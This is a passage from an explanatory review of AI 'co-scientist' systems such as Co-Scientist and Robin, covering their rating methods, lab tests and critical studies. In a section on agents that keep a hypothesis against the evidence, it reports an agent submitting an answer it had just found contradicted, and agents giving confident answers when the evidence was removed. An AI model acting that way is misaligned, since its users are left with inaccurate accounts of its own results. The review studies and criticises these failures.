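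Suppose Co-Scientist is working on the town that sleeps less in June. The street-sweeper hypothesis has just entered with 1,200 points and is compared with the pollen hypothesis, which has 1,300. The street-sweeper hypothesis's probability of winning is 1 / (1 + 10^0.25) = 0.36. With K = 32, a common value in chess, a win would raise its rating by 32 × 0.64, or about 20 points, to 1,220, and lower the pollen hypothesis's rating to 1,280. A loss would lower its rating by only about 12 points, because it was already the less likely winner. The pseudocode in the *Nature* version does not include the value of K that Co-Scientist uses.

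The Bradley-Terry model, an older statistical method, makes the same predictions in another form. It gives each competitor a strength s, and A beats B with probability s_A / (s_A + s_B). If s is 10^(R/400), the sweeper's strength is 1,000 and the pollen's is 1,778, so the sweeper wins with probability 1,000 / 2,778, which is again 0.36. Statisticians usually fit the Bradley-Terry model to all the results at once, so the order of the matches does not matter. Elo ratings change after every match, so they depend on the order, but they are convenient when new hypotheses keep arriving.

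Both methods assume that one number can describe each competitor. If a judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of ratings can reproduce its choices. The ratings also reflect only the judge's choices. In Co-Scientist the judge is Gemini, so a high rating means that Gemini preferred the hypothesis to its rivals.

### Does a higher rating mean a better hypothesis?

Gottweis and colleagues first checked the ratings on the hardest questions from GPQA, a set of multiple-choice problems in biology, physics and chemistry. They gave Co-Scientist each question as a research goal, sorted its answers into bands of 50 rating points, and found that higher bands generally contained more correct answers. The top-rated answer was correct for 78.4% of the questions. This is good evidence that Gemini's debates can identify a sound solution when a problem has one. It doesn't show that they can identify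 a true hypothesis, because that may require an experiment.

For the *Nature* version, the researchers built a test closer to real research, using 200 biology papers that appeared after the model's training ended. Co-Scientist had to recover each paper's hypothesis while a filter kept that paper out of its searches. The researchers then measured how well the reflection agent's scores separated correct hypotheses from incorrect ones, using AUC, the probability that a correct hypothesis scores higher than an incorrect one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. The agent reached 0.521 on its own and 0.597 with feedback from the meta-review agent. On GPQA the figures were 0.629 and 0.634.

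The reviews were therefore only slightly better than guessing on the hypotheses that most resemble a user's. The tournament ranks hypotheses by wins, not these scores, but each debate opens with a summary of the reviews, so a poor review can still influence the result. In the researchers' other tests, debates picked the better of two highly rated ideas more often than a simple comparison did, and nearly removed a bias towards whichever idea was presented second.

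The reflection agent's novelty scores depended heavily on whether it searched the web. It gave the 200 published hypotheses an average score of 6.14 ("very likely novel") without a search and 2.38 (a trivial modification of existing work) with one.

Seven biomedical researchers wrote 15 research goals. For 11 of these, they ranked Co-Scientist's output against that of three single models, from 1 (best) to 4 (worst). Co-Scientist had the best average rank, 2.36, but random ranking would give each system an average of about 2.5, and with only 11 goals the difference of 0.14 could easily be chance. The researchers rated Co-Scientist's output 3.64 out of 5 for novelty and 3.09 for impact.

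Language-model judges favoured Co-Scientist more clearly. Three of four ranked it first on the 11 goals in the preprint, and all four ranked it first on the full 15 in the *Nature* version.

### More computing, higher ratings

Co-Scientist can keep generating and comparing hypotheses for as long as it has computing power. To test whether the hypotheses improve with more time, Gottweis and colleagues took 203 research goals and divided the hypotheses for each into ten batches, in the order they were generated. Both the best rating and the average of the top ten rose from the early batches to the later ones. On the 15 expert goals, Co-Scientist eventually overtook five other language models and the experts' own best guesses, and its ratings were still rising at the end. Two of the newer models, o3-mini-high and DeepSeek R1, came close with far less computing.

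ResearchAgent's scores, by contrast, stopped improving after three rounds of review. Co-Scientist searches for new papers and keeps many hypotheses under consideration, which may explain the difference. But the agents that write later hypotheses can also read a summary of the judges' criticisms of earlier ones, so some of the rise could come from learning what Gemini rates highly. The researchers acknowledge that the rating may favour qualities that do not match accuracy or scientists' preferences.

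Two tests with known answers are better evidence than the ratings that refinement improves a hypothesis. On 134 GPQA questions where a refined answer ranked first, the best original answer was correct 70.9% of the time and the best refined one 75.4%. The margin of error on that gain runs from −2 to 11 points, so the true gain could be zero. On the recent biology papers, refinement raised the average score of the best hypothesis from 4.7 to 5.6 out of 10, with a margin of error on the gain from 0.05 to 1.7. Refinement probably helps, but by much less than a reader might expect from the steadily climbing ratings.

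### Drugs for acute myeloid leukaemia

The first laboratory case was drug repurposing, or finding a new use for an existing drug. Swanson's fish-oil hypothesis addressed a similar problem. Co-Scientist considered 2,300 approved drugs and 34 types of cancer, and scored about 40,700 drug-cancer pairs from 1 to 5. Only 202 pairs scored 5.

Nine cancer doctors from one institution then read 78 of the system's proposals, formatted like research grant applications. They rated most of the proposals highly on every criterion, and the ratings from the two groups of doctors largely agreed (a rank correlation of 0.745). However, another specialist had already removed the implausible proposals, and the doctors saw no proposals by human researchers for comparison. The preprint had reported ratings from only six doctors.

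For the experiments, the researchers chose acute myeloid leukaemia, an aggressive blood cancer. Specialists reviewed the 30 top-ranked candidates and picked five, all of which already had some supporting evidence. Three of the five (binimetinib, pacritinib and cerivastatin) slowed the growth of leukaemia cells in a dish.

Binimetinib, an approved treatment for melanoma, was the most potent. Its IC50, the concentration that cuts growth by half, was as low as 2 nanomolar (nM), where the preprint had given 7 nM. It worked in three of the four leukaemia cell lines and needed a much higher concentration to affect a non-leukaemia line.

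The *Nature* version adds that binimetinib had already shown limited benefit in a trial with leukaemia patients who had been through many other treatments, but that Co-Scientist was proposing it for newly diagnosed patients. Yet when the researchers later asked the system for a detailed clinical analysis, it recommended the drug for frail patients who had already had many treatments, a group similar to the one in the trial.

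The researchers then asked for drugs that nobody had tested against this leukaemia, even in a laboratory. Specialists picked three from the ranked list, and only one worked. This was KIRA6, which blocks IRE1α, a protein that helps cells cope when their other proteins fold badly. The table shows its IC50 in each cell line, where a lower figure means that the drug is more potent:

| Cell line | Type | Preprint | *Nature* version |
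|---|---|---|---|
| KG-1a (KG-1 in the preprint) | leukaemia, stem-like | 13 nM | 10 nM |
| NOMO-1 | leukaemia | not tested | 144 nM |
| TK6 | not leukaemia | not tested | 180 nM |
| HL-60 | leukaemia | 817 nM | 870 nM |
| MOLM-13 | leukaemia with the FLT3-ITD mutation | 517 nM | 1,750 nM |

Co-Scientist had predicted that KIRA6 would work especially well against leukaemia with FLT3-ITD, a mutation that makes relapse more likely, on the grounds that these cells make protein quickly and are already under stress. MOLM-13, the line with that mutation, was the least sensitive of all. The TK6 cells, which the researchers added as a control for the *Nature* version, were about ten times as sensitive. A dose strong enough to slow the FLT3-ITD leukaemia cells would have harmed the control cells more.

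KIRA6 slowed leukaemia cells, but the hypothesis about where and why it would work failed in this test. Gottweis and colleagues suggest that the drug may act best on primitive, stem-like cells such as KG-1a, where its IC50 was 18 times lower than in TK6. They proposed this explanation after seeing the results, and it rests mainly on one cell line, so it is a new hypothesis that needs its own test.

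The idea was moderately novel, according to Co-Scientist's own review. Others had already targeted IRE1α in this leukaemia, though not with KIRA6. The term "repurposing" also applies only loosely to KIRA6. The usual advantage of an existing drug is that doctors know it is safe, but KIRA6 has never been through clinical trials, as Co-Scientist's proposal acknowledges.

The *Nature* version reports seven drug combinations that the preprint did not include. The drugs mostly worked better together than expected in MOLM-13 cells, but some interfered with each other in KG-1a cells. For combinations of three drugs, the researchers plotted the result at whichever dose of the third drug gave the strongest benefit. Picking the best of several noisy measurements tends to exaggerate a benefit, so the positive results for three-drug combinations are less reliable than those for pairs.

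In all, specialists chose eight single drugs, and four of them worked. There is no baseline for this success rate, because nobody tested a matching set that specialists had picked without Co-Scientist, or a random set of cancer drugs. A drug that kills cells in a dish may still fail in patients, according to the journal's press release, Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026).

### Targets for liver fibrosis

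Liver fibrosis, the build-up of scar tissue in the liver, has few treatments. Gary Peltz, a professor at Stanford, gave Co-Scientist a single prompt about epigenomic changes, which are chemical changes that alter gene activity without changing the DNA sequence. Specialists selected three of its 15 top-ranked hypotheses, each of which involved blocking a different kind of protein: histone deacetylases (HDACs), DNMT1 or BRD4.

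*Google's AI co-scientist just solved a biological mystery* (Dolan, 2025) describes how Peltz's team tested them on hepatic organoids, small clusters of human liver cells grown from stem cells. The team triggered scarring with the signalling protein TGF-beta and added the drugs. Those that block HDACs and BRD4 reduced scarring, and one of them, the approved cancer drug vorinostat, also seemed to help healthy liver cells grow. A drug that blocks DNMT1 was too toxic to pursue.

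Unlike the leukaemia study, this experiment compared Co-Scientist's choices with a human's. Peltz picked two further targets that had more support in the literature, and drugs against them did not reduce scarring. The comparison is fair but very small. If only two of the five targets could work, a random choice of three would include both 30% of the time.

Researchers disagree more about whether the targets were new. Peltz searched PubMed, a database of biomedical papers, and found more than 180,000 papers on liver fibrosis. Only seven mentioned vorinostat, and two of those had tested it against the disease. But Steven O'Reilly of the biotechnology company Alcyomics told *New Scientist* in 2025 that the drugs were already well known to counter fibrosis and that he saw nothing new in the result.

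Peltz and O'Reilly can both be right, because Peltz counted papers on one drug and O'Reilly was talking about drugs of this kind. BRD4 is the clearest example of a target that was already known. "BRD4 is a novel therapeutic target for liver fibrosis" was published in 2015, so the press release goes too far when it credits Co-Scientist with discovering new drug targets for the disease. Co-Scientist picked two promising targets out of a very large literature, which is useful to a laboratory that can test only a few.

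The organoid experiments also do not show whether vorinostat can reduce existing scarring, as many patients would need. Peltz told Dolan that the team was collecting data on this.

### How a genetic element spreads between bacteria

In the third case, the answer was already known but unpublished. Phages are viruses that infect bacteria. Each has a head, or capsid, that holds its DNA, and a tail that attaches to the bacterium. Most phages can infect only one species or strain. Some stretches of bacterial DNA spread from cell to cell with the help of phages. One family of these stretches, the cf-PICIs, makes its own heads but no tails.

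José Penadés, Tiago Costa and their colleagues at Imperial College London wanted to know how identical cf-PICIs had got into many different species. After years of experiments, they found that cf-PICIs leave the cell as heads without tails, then attach to tails from various phages, including phages that infect other species. These tails let them enter new hosts. Before publishing, the team gave Co-Scientist the same question.

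Two days later, Co-Scientist returned five ranked hypotheses. The first was that cf-PICIs widen their host range by interacting with the tails of diverse phages, which matched the laboratory's main finding. Dolan reports that other leading models did not produce this answer. News coverage contrasted the two days with the researchers' decade of work, much of which went into experiments. Co-Scientist produced no evidence for the hypothesis, and a laboratory that did not know the answer would have had five hypotheses to test.

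The main objection is that much of the answer had already been published. In 2023 Penadés's group published "A widespread family of phage-inducible chromosomal islands only steals bacteriophage tails to spread in nature". *New Scientist* reported that Co-Scientist had access to this paper. Penadés replied that everything had been published, but in separate pieces, and that the system had put them together.

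That reply makes the case look much like Swanson's ABC model. The 2023 paper connected cf-PICIs with phage tails, and general knowledge about phages connects tails with the species a phage can infect. The remaining step was to see that tails from different phages would carry cf-PICIs into different species. That step is short once the two facts are side by side, but the group took time to make it. According to *New Scientist*, the researchers had assumed in 2023 that the elements could take tails only from phages in the same cell. Co-Scientist may have succeeded partly because it did not make that assumption.

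The wording of the question also helped. The question was why cf-PICIs, "but not other types of PICIs or satellites", turn up in different species. A major difference between cf-PICIs and their relatives is that cf-PICIs make their own heads, so the contrast was a clue to look at heads and what they attach to. Someone who did not know the answer might not have drawn that contrast.

Another of the system's hypotheses on the same question was that cf-PICIs also travel in vesicles, small bubbles that bacteria shed. The reflection agent found several published observations that fitted this idea, such as that the bacteria concerned readily release and absorb vesicles. Those observations would be true whether or not cf-PICIs travel that way, so they do little to distinguish the vesicle hypothesis from the one the laboratory had confirmed.

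## Robin and other systems that revise hypotheses after experiments (2025 and 2026)

When KIRA6 did not work best on the leukaemia cells where Co-Scientist had predicted it would, Gottweis and colleagues proposed the next explanation themselves. Robin, a system from the non-profit laboratory FutureHouse in San Francisco, automates part of that step by analysing the results of an experiment and proposing what to test next. Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Robin*, used it to look for treatments for dry age-related macular degeneration, a leading cause of blindness in rich countries. *Nature* published a revised version in May 2026, the same week as the Co-Scientist paper.

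### From a disease to a ranked list of drugs

Robin combines three agents. Crow writes short summaries of the literature, Falcon writes long reports on a single subject, and Finch analyses data by writing and running code. OpenAI's o4-mini writes the hypotheses and Claude 3.7 Sonnet compares them. The user enters the name of a disease, and the work then goes as follows:

1. Robin writes general questions about the disease, and Crow answers them from published papers (151 of them for macular degeneration).
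2. Robin proposes ten processes that might cause the disease. For each one, Crow describes an assay, a laboratory test that could show whether a drug affects the process.
3. Claude compares the ten descriptions in all 45 possible pairs, and the winner becomes the experiment.
4. After a second search, of about 400 papers, Robin proposes 30 existing drugs that might do well in the assay. Falcon writes a report on each.
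5. Claude compares 300 of the 435 possible pairs of drugs, and the Bradley-Terry model turns the wins into a ranking.
6. People test drugs from the top of the list and upload the measurements. Finch analyses them, and Robin uses the findings to propose follow-up experiments and a new list of drugs.

For macular degeneration, the top-ranked process was phagocytosis, in which a cell swallows and digests material from outside. The retinal pigment epithelium, a layer of cells behind the eye's light-sensing cells, clears their debris this way, but less effectively in people with the disease. Robin proposed finding a drug that increases phagocytosis in the epithelial cells.

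To write the judge's instructions, Ghareeb and colleagues had specialists compare pairs of Robin's drug proposals and had another language model describe their preferences. On average, 7.25 of the judge's top ten drugs were also in the specialists' top ten, more than twice what a random choice would give. But the specialists' own preferences were inconsistent. When they saw the same pair twice, they made the same choice only 61% of the time, compared with 88% for the judge. These comparisons don't test whether the preferred drugs work better. The judge's instructions rank existing evidence above novelty, which favours drugs already studied in a similar setting.

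### The human share of the work

Rodriques, Hinks and colleagues (2025) say in *Demonstrating end-to-end scientific discovery with Robin* that Robin generated every hypothesis, chose every experiment and analyzed all the data, while people carried out the physical experiments. The preprint describes people doing more of the work than this.

The researchers decided how many drugs to test and at what dose. Robin had suggested feeding the cells fluorescent pieces of light-sensing cells, which they swallow in the eye, but the researchers used beads because those were available. In their instructions to Finch, they recommended a way to separate live single cells from debris and a statistical test. A person matched the RNA sequences to the human genome before Finch compared gene activity. Ghareeb and colleagues acknowledge that Finch relies heavily on instructions from specialists.

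In the first version of Robin, the language model could choose which tool to use next. It almost always used the tools in the same order, so the researchers switched to a fixed script.

### Ripasudil, KL001 and ABCA1

In the first round, the researchers tested five top-ranked candidates, including one pair of drugs. Finch's analysis identified Y-27632, a laboratory compound that blocks rho kinase (ROCK), an enzyme that helps control the cell's internal skeleton. Y-27632 nearly doubled phagocytosis, according to *Put the Lab in the Loop*, an article about the *Nature* version.

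Robin then proposed more drugs, and the researchers tested ten. The best was ripasudil, another ROCK blocker, which Japan has approved for glaucoma. By Finch's analysis, it raised phagocytosis 7.5-fold compared with the solvent alone. A person who analysed the same data found a 1.75-fold increase. In the *Nature* version, Finch's figure is 1.89-fold.

The beads glow only in the acidic compartment where a cell digests what it has swallowed, so the raw result is the brightness of thousands of cells. An analyst decides which of the recorded particles are live single cells, and different choices give different averages. The human analyst also subtracted background light, but the preprint describes that background as minimal, so this step does not explain a fourfold gap. Finch's results can vary between runs on identical data, so the researchers can run it ten times and look for a consensus, which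 guards against an error in a single run but not against one that most runs share.

Ripasudil outperformed Y-27632, the earlier drug, and Ghareeb and colleagues take this as a sign that Robin improves its hypotheses from one round to the next. But they tested ripasudil at 100 micromolar and Y-27632 at 20, the highest dose they found for each drug in the literature. Ripasudil may have done better because the cells got five times as much of it. The researchers concede that a definitive comparison would need other doses and longer exposure.

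KL001 is the more surprising candidate. It acts on cryptochrome, a protein in the cell's daily clock, and shifting the clock is supposed to make the cells swallow more. The preprint listed KL001 among the compounds but did not discuss it. In a May 2026 update, Rodriques and colleagues highlight its mechanism, which to their knowledge nobody had proposed. They also report further validation in primary human cells, which come directly from tissue instead of a long-established laboratory line, but they do not say how large KL001's effect was.

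Between the two rounds of drug tests, Robin recommended measuring gene activity in cells treated with Y-27632. Finch found that the gene ABCA1 was three times as active as in untreated cells (adjusted p ≈ 2 × 10⁻⁸³). ABCA1 makes a pump that moves cholesterol and other fats out of cells. Ghareeb and colleagues suggest it as a possible new target in macular degeneration. It belongs to the same family as ABCA4, which researchers already regard as a target in the disease.

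The tiny p-value makes it very unlikely that chance explains the change in those samples, but it isn't evidence that ABCA1 made the cells swallow more or matters in the disease. Cells that have just taken in a lot of material might switch on the pump as a consequence, a possibility Ghareeb and colleagues leave open. Repeating the assay with the gene disabled would help to show whether ABCA1 contributes to the increase. The preprint's summary also presents the experiment as explaining how ripasudil works, although the cells had received Y-27632.

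### Whether the drug was an obvious choice

In *An AI-Powered Scientist Proposes a Treatment for Blindness*, Tran quotes the neuroscientist Konrad Kording, who read the study but took no part in it, as saying that "anyone in the field would have known about this being a meaningful hypothesis". A 2017 review had already discussed ROCK as a drug target for diseases of the retina.

The team replied that, to its knowledge, nobody had proposed ROCK blockers for the dry form of macular degeneration. Earlier proposals concerned the wet form and other diseases in which new blood vessels grow in the eye. The team said the hypothesis would have been very difficult to reach without the agents, though it did not claim that the hypothesis was a bold leap. Andrew White, a co-founder of FutureHouse, told Tran that people who call the idea obvious in retrospect must believe it.

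Both sides have a point, because they are talking about different steps. Robin's literature search had found a paper in which Y-27632 improved phagocytosis in poorly performing retinal cells from human donors. Other papers tied weak phagocytosis to macular degeneration. Robin connected the two findings, as Swanson did with fish oil, and perhaps nobody had published that connection. But the first round of experiments mostly confirmed a known effect, and the second replaced one ROCK blocker with another. A specialist who knew both sets of papers could have reached the same result quickly. KL001 is a better answer to Kording's objection, if the effect holds up.

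Robin's judgement of what is new also looks unreliable for other diseases. Ghareeb and colleagues published its drug lists for ten of them to show that the system works more broadly. Robin's instructions were to propose compounds that are new for the disease, but its glaucoma list includes ripasudil, which is already a glaucoma drug.

### Loops that include the laboratory

People carried out Robin's experiments by hand, whereas Eve, the successor to the robot scientist Adam, does its own laboratory work. King, who led the development of both robots, describes Eve as a system for early drug discovery that screens compounds and uses the results to choose which to test next.

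A team at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, with King as senior author, has added language models and automated reasoning to Eve and used it to study brewer's yeast. In *AI scientist autonomously generates and validates new biological discoveries*, Wik (2026) reports that the system starts from the yeast's genome, its metabolism and earlier studies. It identifies questions, recommends experiments, evaluates the outcomes and uses them to refine its account of the yeast. People still set the priorities, interpret the wider significance and oversee the ethics. Wik reports new discoveries but does not say how many hypotheses the system tested or confirmed.

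An extended version of Google's Co-Scientist has worked with a semi-automated reactor that deposits thin films from hot gases. *Accelerating Scientific Research with Gemini in the Real-World* reports that the system designed a safer route to MXenes, which are sheets of metal and carbon or nitrogen only a few atoms thick. The reactor produced a layered material that resembles a known MXene, but the researchers have not confirmed its atomic structure. Co-Scientist also took minutes to adapt recipes for three single-layer semiconductor films to the laboratory's equipment, and all three films grew in a single attempt. The films are well-known materials, so the result is better evidence of practical skill than of new ideas.

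In another test, Co-Scientist used a few images of engineered *E. coli* to predict how the colonies would spread at different doses of a chemical trigger. The predictions matched the laboratory's unpublished measurements. As with the phage question, researchers already knew the answer, but here the system had to predict quantities.

OpenScientist closes a loop without a laboratory, by analysing data that already exist. Roberts, Abrams and colleagues (2026), in *OpenScientist*, had specialists evaluate it on four medical cases:

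- In a study of Alzheimer's disease, it identified a blood marker, %ptau217, as the best predictor of whether a brain scan shows amyloid deposits. Researchers already use this marker, so the result mainly shows that the analysis was sound.
- From proteins in blood, it built a model that predicts survival about as well as published models do.
- From gene activity in nerve cells, it proposed that tangles of the protein tau are linked to changes in the acidity of lysosomes, the compartments where cells break down waste.
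- In data on multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, it generated hypotheses that held in a second group of patients.

The analyses took minutes, but Roberts and colleagues estimate that people would have needed weeks or months. For the myeloma case, they also gave the system randomised data as a control, and it distinguished the real signal from the random one. The lysosome proposal still needs to be tested in an experiment.

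*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) concludes from a range of such laboratories that language models can complete parts of the design, make, test and analyse cycle within a limited experimental setup. It also cites a 2025 study in which models that could answer questions about a field were not reliably competent in the laboratory.

### Agents that keep a hypothesis against the evidence

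A loop of hypothesis and experiment is useful only if contrary results change the hypothesis. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI agents revise their hypotheses this way, using more than 25,000 runs across eight kinds of task. Some tasks had a set procedure, such as simulating a material. Others required the agent to form and test hypotheses, for example to identify the metal ions in an unknown solution by adding reagents and watching for colours and precipitates. Each agent combined one of three language models with one of two simple programs that let the model call tools and read the results.

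The researchers then examined about 620 runs step by step. Claude Sonnet 4.5 labelled each step as a hypothesis, a test, a piece of evidence, a judgement or a commitment, and marked which steps drew on which. In a sample of 25 runs, specialists agreed with 95.7% of its labels. Agents left at least one piece of evidence unused in 68% of the runs, and revised a hypothesis after contrary evidence in 26%. The models differed a good deal:

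| Share of runs that contain | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-4o | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|
| a revision after contrary evidence | 41% | 21% | 13% |
| a contradiction that the agent never resolved | 23% | 24% | 8% |
| evidence that the agent never used | 81% | 77% | 35% |
| a hypothesis that the agent never tested | 48% | 44% | 72% |

In one run, Claude had to work out the structure of a molecule from its spectra. It proposed an isopropyl ester, simulated the spectrum and found a signal for six hydrogen atoms where the real spectrum showed three. It wrote "So this isn't isopropyl ester". Two messages later, it submitted the isopropyl ester as its answer, reasoning that simulations can have errors.

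The 26% is a share of all runs, including those in which the first hypothesis was right and there was nothing to revise, but Science News' *AI bots ignore evidence. Can we trust them with science?* presents it as the rate at which agents successfully used contradictory evidence. The share of runs with an unresolved contradiction, at most 24% for any model, measures the failure to use such evidence more directly. The figure for unused evidence also depends on how much evidence an agent collects. Claude was the best of the three models but had the highest figure, probably because it ran more tests and so had more results to overlook.

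Even with these corrections, the failure is common enough to matter in an unsupervised loop. It was also hard to fix without retraining the model. The researchers gave agents the opening steps of earlier successful runs, which helped on tasks with a set procedure, but agents identifying ions and molecules improved only when they received nearly the whole solution. The choice between the two programs accounted for 1.5% of the explained variation in success, compared with 41.4% for the model's reasoning ability. Ríos-García and colleagues conclude that developers will have to train models to reason this way.

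However, the study covers only two simple programs, which have far less structure than systems like Robin and Co-Scientist. Its models are from 2024 and 2025, and stronger ones have since replaced them. Claude revised its hypotheses three times as often as the weakest model, so the newest models may well do better.

*Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (2026) gives a more recent reason for caution. Researchers gave agents data-analysis problems, then removed or reversed the evidence behind the correct answer. When the evidence was missing, the agents' output mentioned the loss, but the Claude agents still gave answers that earned 77% of the benchmark's credit. Reversing the evidence often left the answer unchanged. Harmless edits, such as renaming genes, changed answers no more often than a rerun did, so random variation does not explain the result. The models may have relied on what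 they had learned in training. A scientist might reasonably distrust data that contradict an established finding, but that would not justify a confident answer when the data are missing. The Claude agents attempted only 22 problems, three times each.

Some researchers instead make the agent keep a record of its beliefs. In *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (2026), agents that only planned their work moved from hypotheses to tests and evidence, then to more hypotheses or tests, without ever stating a belief and updating it. They did update their beliefs under a protocol that attached a probability to every hypothesis and a piece of evidence to every change, and some beliefs reversed in both directions. *EvoSCM* (2026) describes a system that writes its beliefs as a causal model, a set of statements about which variables affect which, so that a failed prediction can be traced to the statement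 behind it. These results suggest that structure around the model can help more than Ríos-García and colleagues found, although a recorded revision may still be wrong.

Robin avoids much of the problem because its loop requires little revision. A drug that fails the assay drops off the list. The larger hypothesis, that stronger phagocytosis would slow macular degeneration, stayed fixed, and no assay result could have contradicted it.

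### How many attempts, and compared with what

Suppose that one in ten of the drugs a biologist might sensibly try would raise phagocytosis in Robin's assay. Testing 5 of them would give a 41% chance of finding at least one that works, and testing 15 would give a 79% chance. A single success is therefore weak evidence for the method that chose the drugs. Judging the method requires knowing how many drugs were tested and what another way of choosing them would have found.

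It is unclear how many of Robin's candidates were tested. The preprint describes five candidates in the first round and ten in the second, but Rodriques and colleagues say the first round had ten. The preprint's list of doses contains 21 compounds, which make 20 treatments because the researchers gave two of them together. One of the five first-round candidates, the protein MFGE8, also appears in the preprint as a positive control, a treatment included because researchers expect it to work.

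The experiment compared ripasudil only with untreated cells, so it shows that the drug has an effect but not whether Robin chose well. The measured effect also comes from the round in which ripasudil was the best of ten, so a repeat experiment might find a smaller effect.

Few of the other studies do better. Co-Scientist's leukaemia test reports how many candidates were tested but has no comparison, and its fibrosis test has both but covered only five targets. The semiconductor film study reports three successes in three attempts but doesn't compare them with a specialist's recipes. OpenScientist's test on randomised data checks only whether the system finds patterns where there are none, as did POPPER's test with shuffled columns.

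*Genesis* (2024), a paper from King's group, reports that Eve's way of selecting compounds outperformed standard screening, which tests a whole library of compounds without choosing among them. The evidence is an economic model rather than a head-to-head experiment, but cost per success is a useful measure. Eve's best-known finding is that triclosan, an ingredient of some toothpastes, blocks an enzyme in malaria parasites, including drug-resistant forms of the enzyme.

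Large drug screens are a serious alternative to systems that read papers. Ghareeb and colleagues mention dabrafenib, a cancer drug whose action researchers understood well by 2010. Ten years later, a large screen revealed that it also protects hearing. They argue that someone could have worked this out from the literature much sooner, which is plausible, but the screen found it without any hypothesis. Robin's advantage would have to be finding a working drug among 15 candidates instead of thousands.

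Testing that advantage would be cheap by the standards of medicine, because in Robin's assay cells spend one hour with a drug and three more with the beads, on plates that hold 96 samples each. The researchers could have added ten drugs chosen by an ophthalmologist and ten drawn at random from a drug library, hidden the labels from the analyst and compared the success rates.

Unpublished failures hide how many ideas were tested in the rest of science too. According to Clinical Laboratory International, the *Nature* papers on Robin and Co-Scientist both call for better access to negative and unpublished results. A system that reads only about successes can't learn which plausible ideas have already failed.

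### From cells to patients

Robin's candidates would need preclinical tests and clinical trials, according to Nature Asia. The preprint's main results come from ARPE-19, a line of retinal cells that laboratories have grown since the 1990s. The cells took up beads for three hours, whereas macular degeneration develops over years. The experiment does not show whether a safe dose of ripasudil would reach the back of the eye at the concentration used in the dish, or whether the effect would last.

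Even a lasting effect might not help, because weak phagocytosis could be a result of the disease rather than a cause. The disease might then progress even if a drug restored phagocytosis. Patients also differ in ways that a dish of identical cells cannot show, as they did in the fish-oil trial.

Ripasudil is further along than KL001 because doctors already use it in the eye and know a good deal about its safety there. KL001 is the more original proposal, but nobody has given it to a person, so it would need years of safety work before a trial.

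## Authors and automated judges rate generated hypotheses (2026)

Most generated hypotheses are never tested in a laboratory. A person or a language model reads them and picks the few that deserve an experiment. The largest study of how well these readers judge is *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, by Honglin Bao, James Evans and colleagues, most of them at the University of Chicago. The researchers had language models write hypotheses about the puzzles in recent papers, asked the papers' authors to rate the hypotheses, and checked whether automated judges gave similar ratings.

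### Hypotheses about the authors' own puzzles

The researchers collected 121,640 preprints (papers posted online before peer review), all from after 2023. About 68% were in biology, 20% in medicine, 9% in the social sciences and 3% in chemistry. To limit contamination, the researchers left out arXiv, the main archive for computing and mathematics, because developers commonly train models on its full text.

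For each paper, OpenAI's o3-mini extracted the authors' hypotheses, the puzzle they addressed and the factual background. One puzzle was why studies disagree about whether gut bacteria shorten or lengthen the lives of fruit flies. The authors hypothesized that the bacteria shorten life on protein-rich diets and extend it on protein-poor ones. The researchers then gave the puzzle and background to 26 language models, each of which wrote as many hypotheses as the authors had. Seven were reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. One of these, o4-mini, proposed that the bacteria shorten life by speeding up the gut wall's decline with age.

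A puzzle can give the answer away, since "does A increase B?" is almost the hypothesis "A increases B". To filter out such cases, the researchers had GPT-4.1 rephrase 1,000 of the authors' hypotheses 20 times each. An embedding similarity threshold of 0.82 caught 95% of the rephrasings, so they discarded any puzzle or background with a sentence more similar than that to the authors' hypothesis. Two graduate students then read 300 of the remaining inputs. One found no hint of the answer's direction in 92% of them, and the other found none in 82%. Nearly all the hints came from puzzles that stated a goal, such as how to clear the tumour cells left after chemotherapy, which implies that something clears the cells but doesn't reveal what.

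Of the 112,101 invited authors, 6,749 (6%) took part. Each got five hypotheses about their own paper, chosen to differ as much as possible, and rated them from 1 to 9 on novelty, feasibility, probability of being true and their willingness to pursue them. After a comprehension test and the removal of careless answers, 25,139 sets of ratings from 5,259 scientists remained. The respondents resembled the other invited authors in career length, publications, citations and earlier work involving AI.

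Authors know their own puzzle better than almost any outside reviewer does. But they all knew that the hypotheses came from AI, and they did not rate their own hypotheses on the same scales. The survey can therefore show which AI hypotheses scientists prefer, but not whether they prefer them to human ones. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and each wrote its hypotheses in a single attempt, without the rounds of revision that Co-Scientist uses.

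### Proposing that an effect is absent

For the fruit-fly puzzle, Gemma 3 12B, a small Google model, proposed instead that the bacteria have no effect on lifespan once all the flies take in the same nutrients. Bao and colleagues call this a substantive null hypothesis, a prediction that an expected effect does not exist. It differs from the null hypotheses that POPPER tests, which researchers state only to refute them.

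Authors proposed a null hypothesis in 0.8% of papers, and nearly every model did so in fewer than 0.4%. In 90.6% of the cases where authors proposed one, no model did. The gap persisted when the models read the paper's full introduction, could search the web, or worked from journal articles published in 2026.

Both rates are very small, and the program that detected nulls made errors about as often as nulls occur, roughly 5 times in 1,000 in tests on artificial examples. Such errors should affect human and machine hypotheses alike, so the gap is probably real, but its size is uncertain. The authors also had an advantage, because they may have written some of their hypotheses after seeing the results. The researchers asked the models for "publishable, novel, and feasible" hypotheses, which may discourage nulls, since journals rarely publish them.

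The researchers suspect the cause is the training text, which contains far more reports of effects than of their absence. Training a model to follow instructions does not consistently explain the gap, since it reduced the rate of nulls by 71% and 91% in two small models but raised it by 3% in a third.

A prediction of no effect can be the most useful hypothesis available. In the 1989 trial of fish oil, patients with secondary Raynaud's did not benefit. Users of a system that almost never predicts such a result have to think of it themselves.

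A related trend appears in 38.9 million published papers in medicine and the social sciences. The share of abstracts that do not report a missing effect was falling before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and rose afterwards. The timing alone cannot show that AI caused the rise. AI editing alone is unlikely to explain it, because the rate of such reports did not change when the researchers had a model polish 100,000 abstracts from 2019.

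The models did better on variety. Hypotheses from the ordinary chat models clustered, but those from the reasoning models were spread about as widely as the authors' own. The researchers measured the spread with embeddings, so some of it may come from differences in wording.

### What scientists said they would pursue

To find out what makes scientists want to pursue a hypothesis, Bao and colleagues compared each scientist's five ratings with one another, so that generous and harsh raters counted equally. A hypothesis that a scientist rated one point higher than usual for probability of being true scored 0.31 points higher on willingness to pursue. A one-point increase added 0.13 points for feasibility and 0.12 for novelty. Scientists therefore cared about novelty, but less than half as much as about probability.

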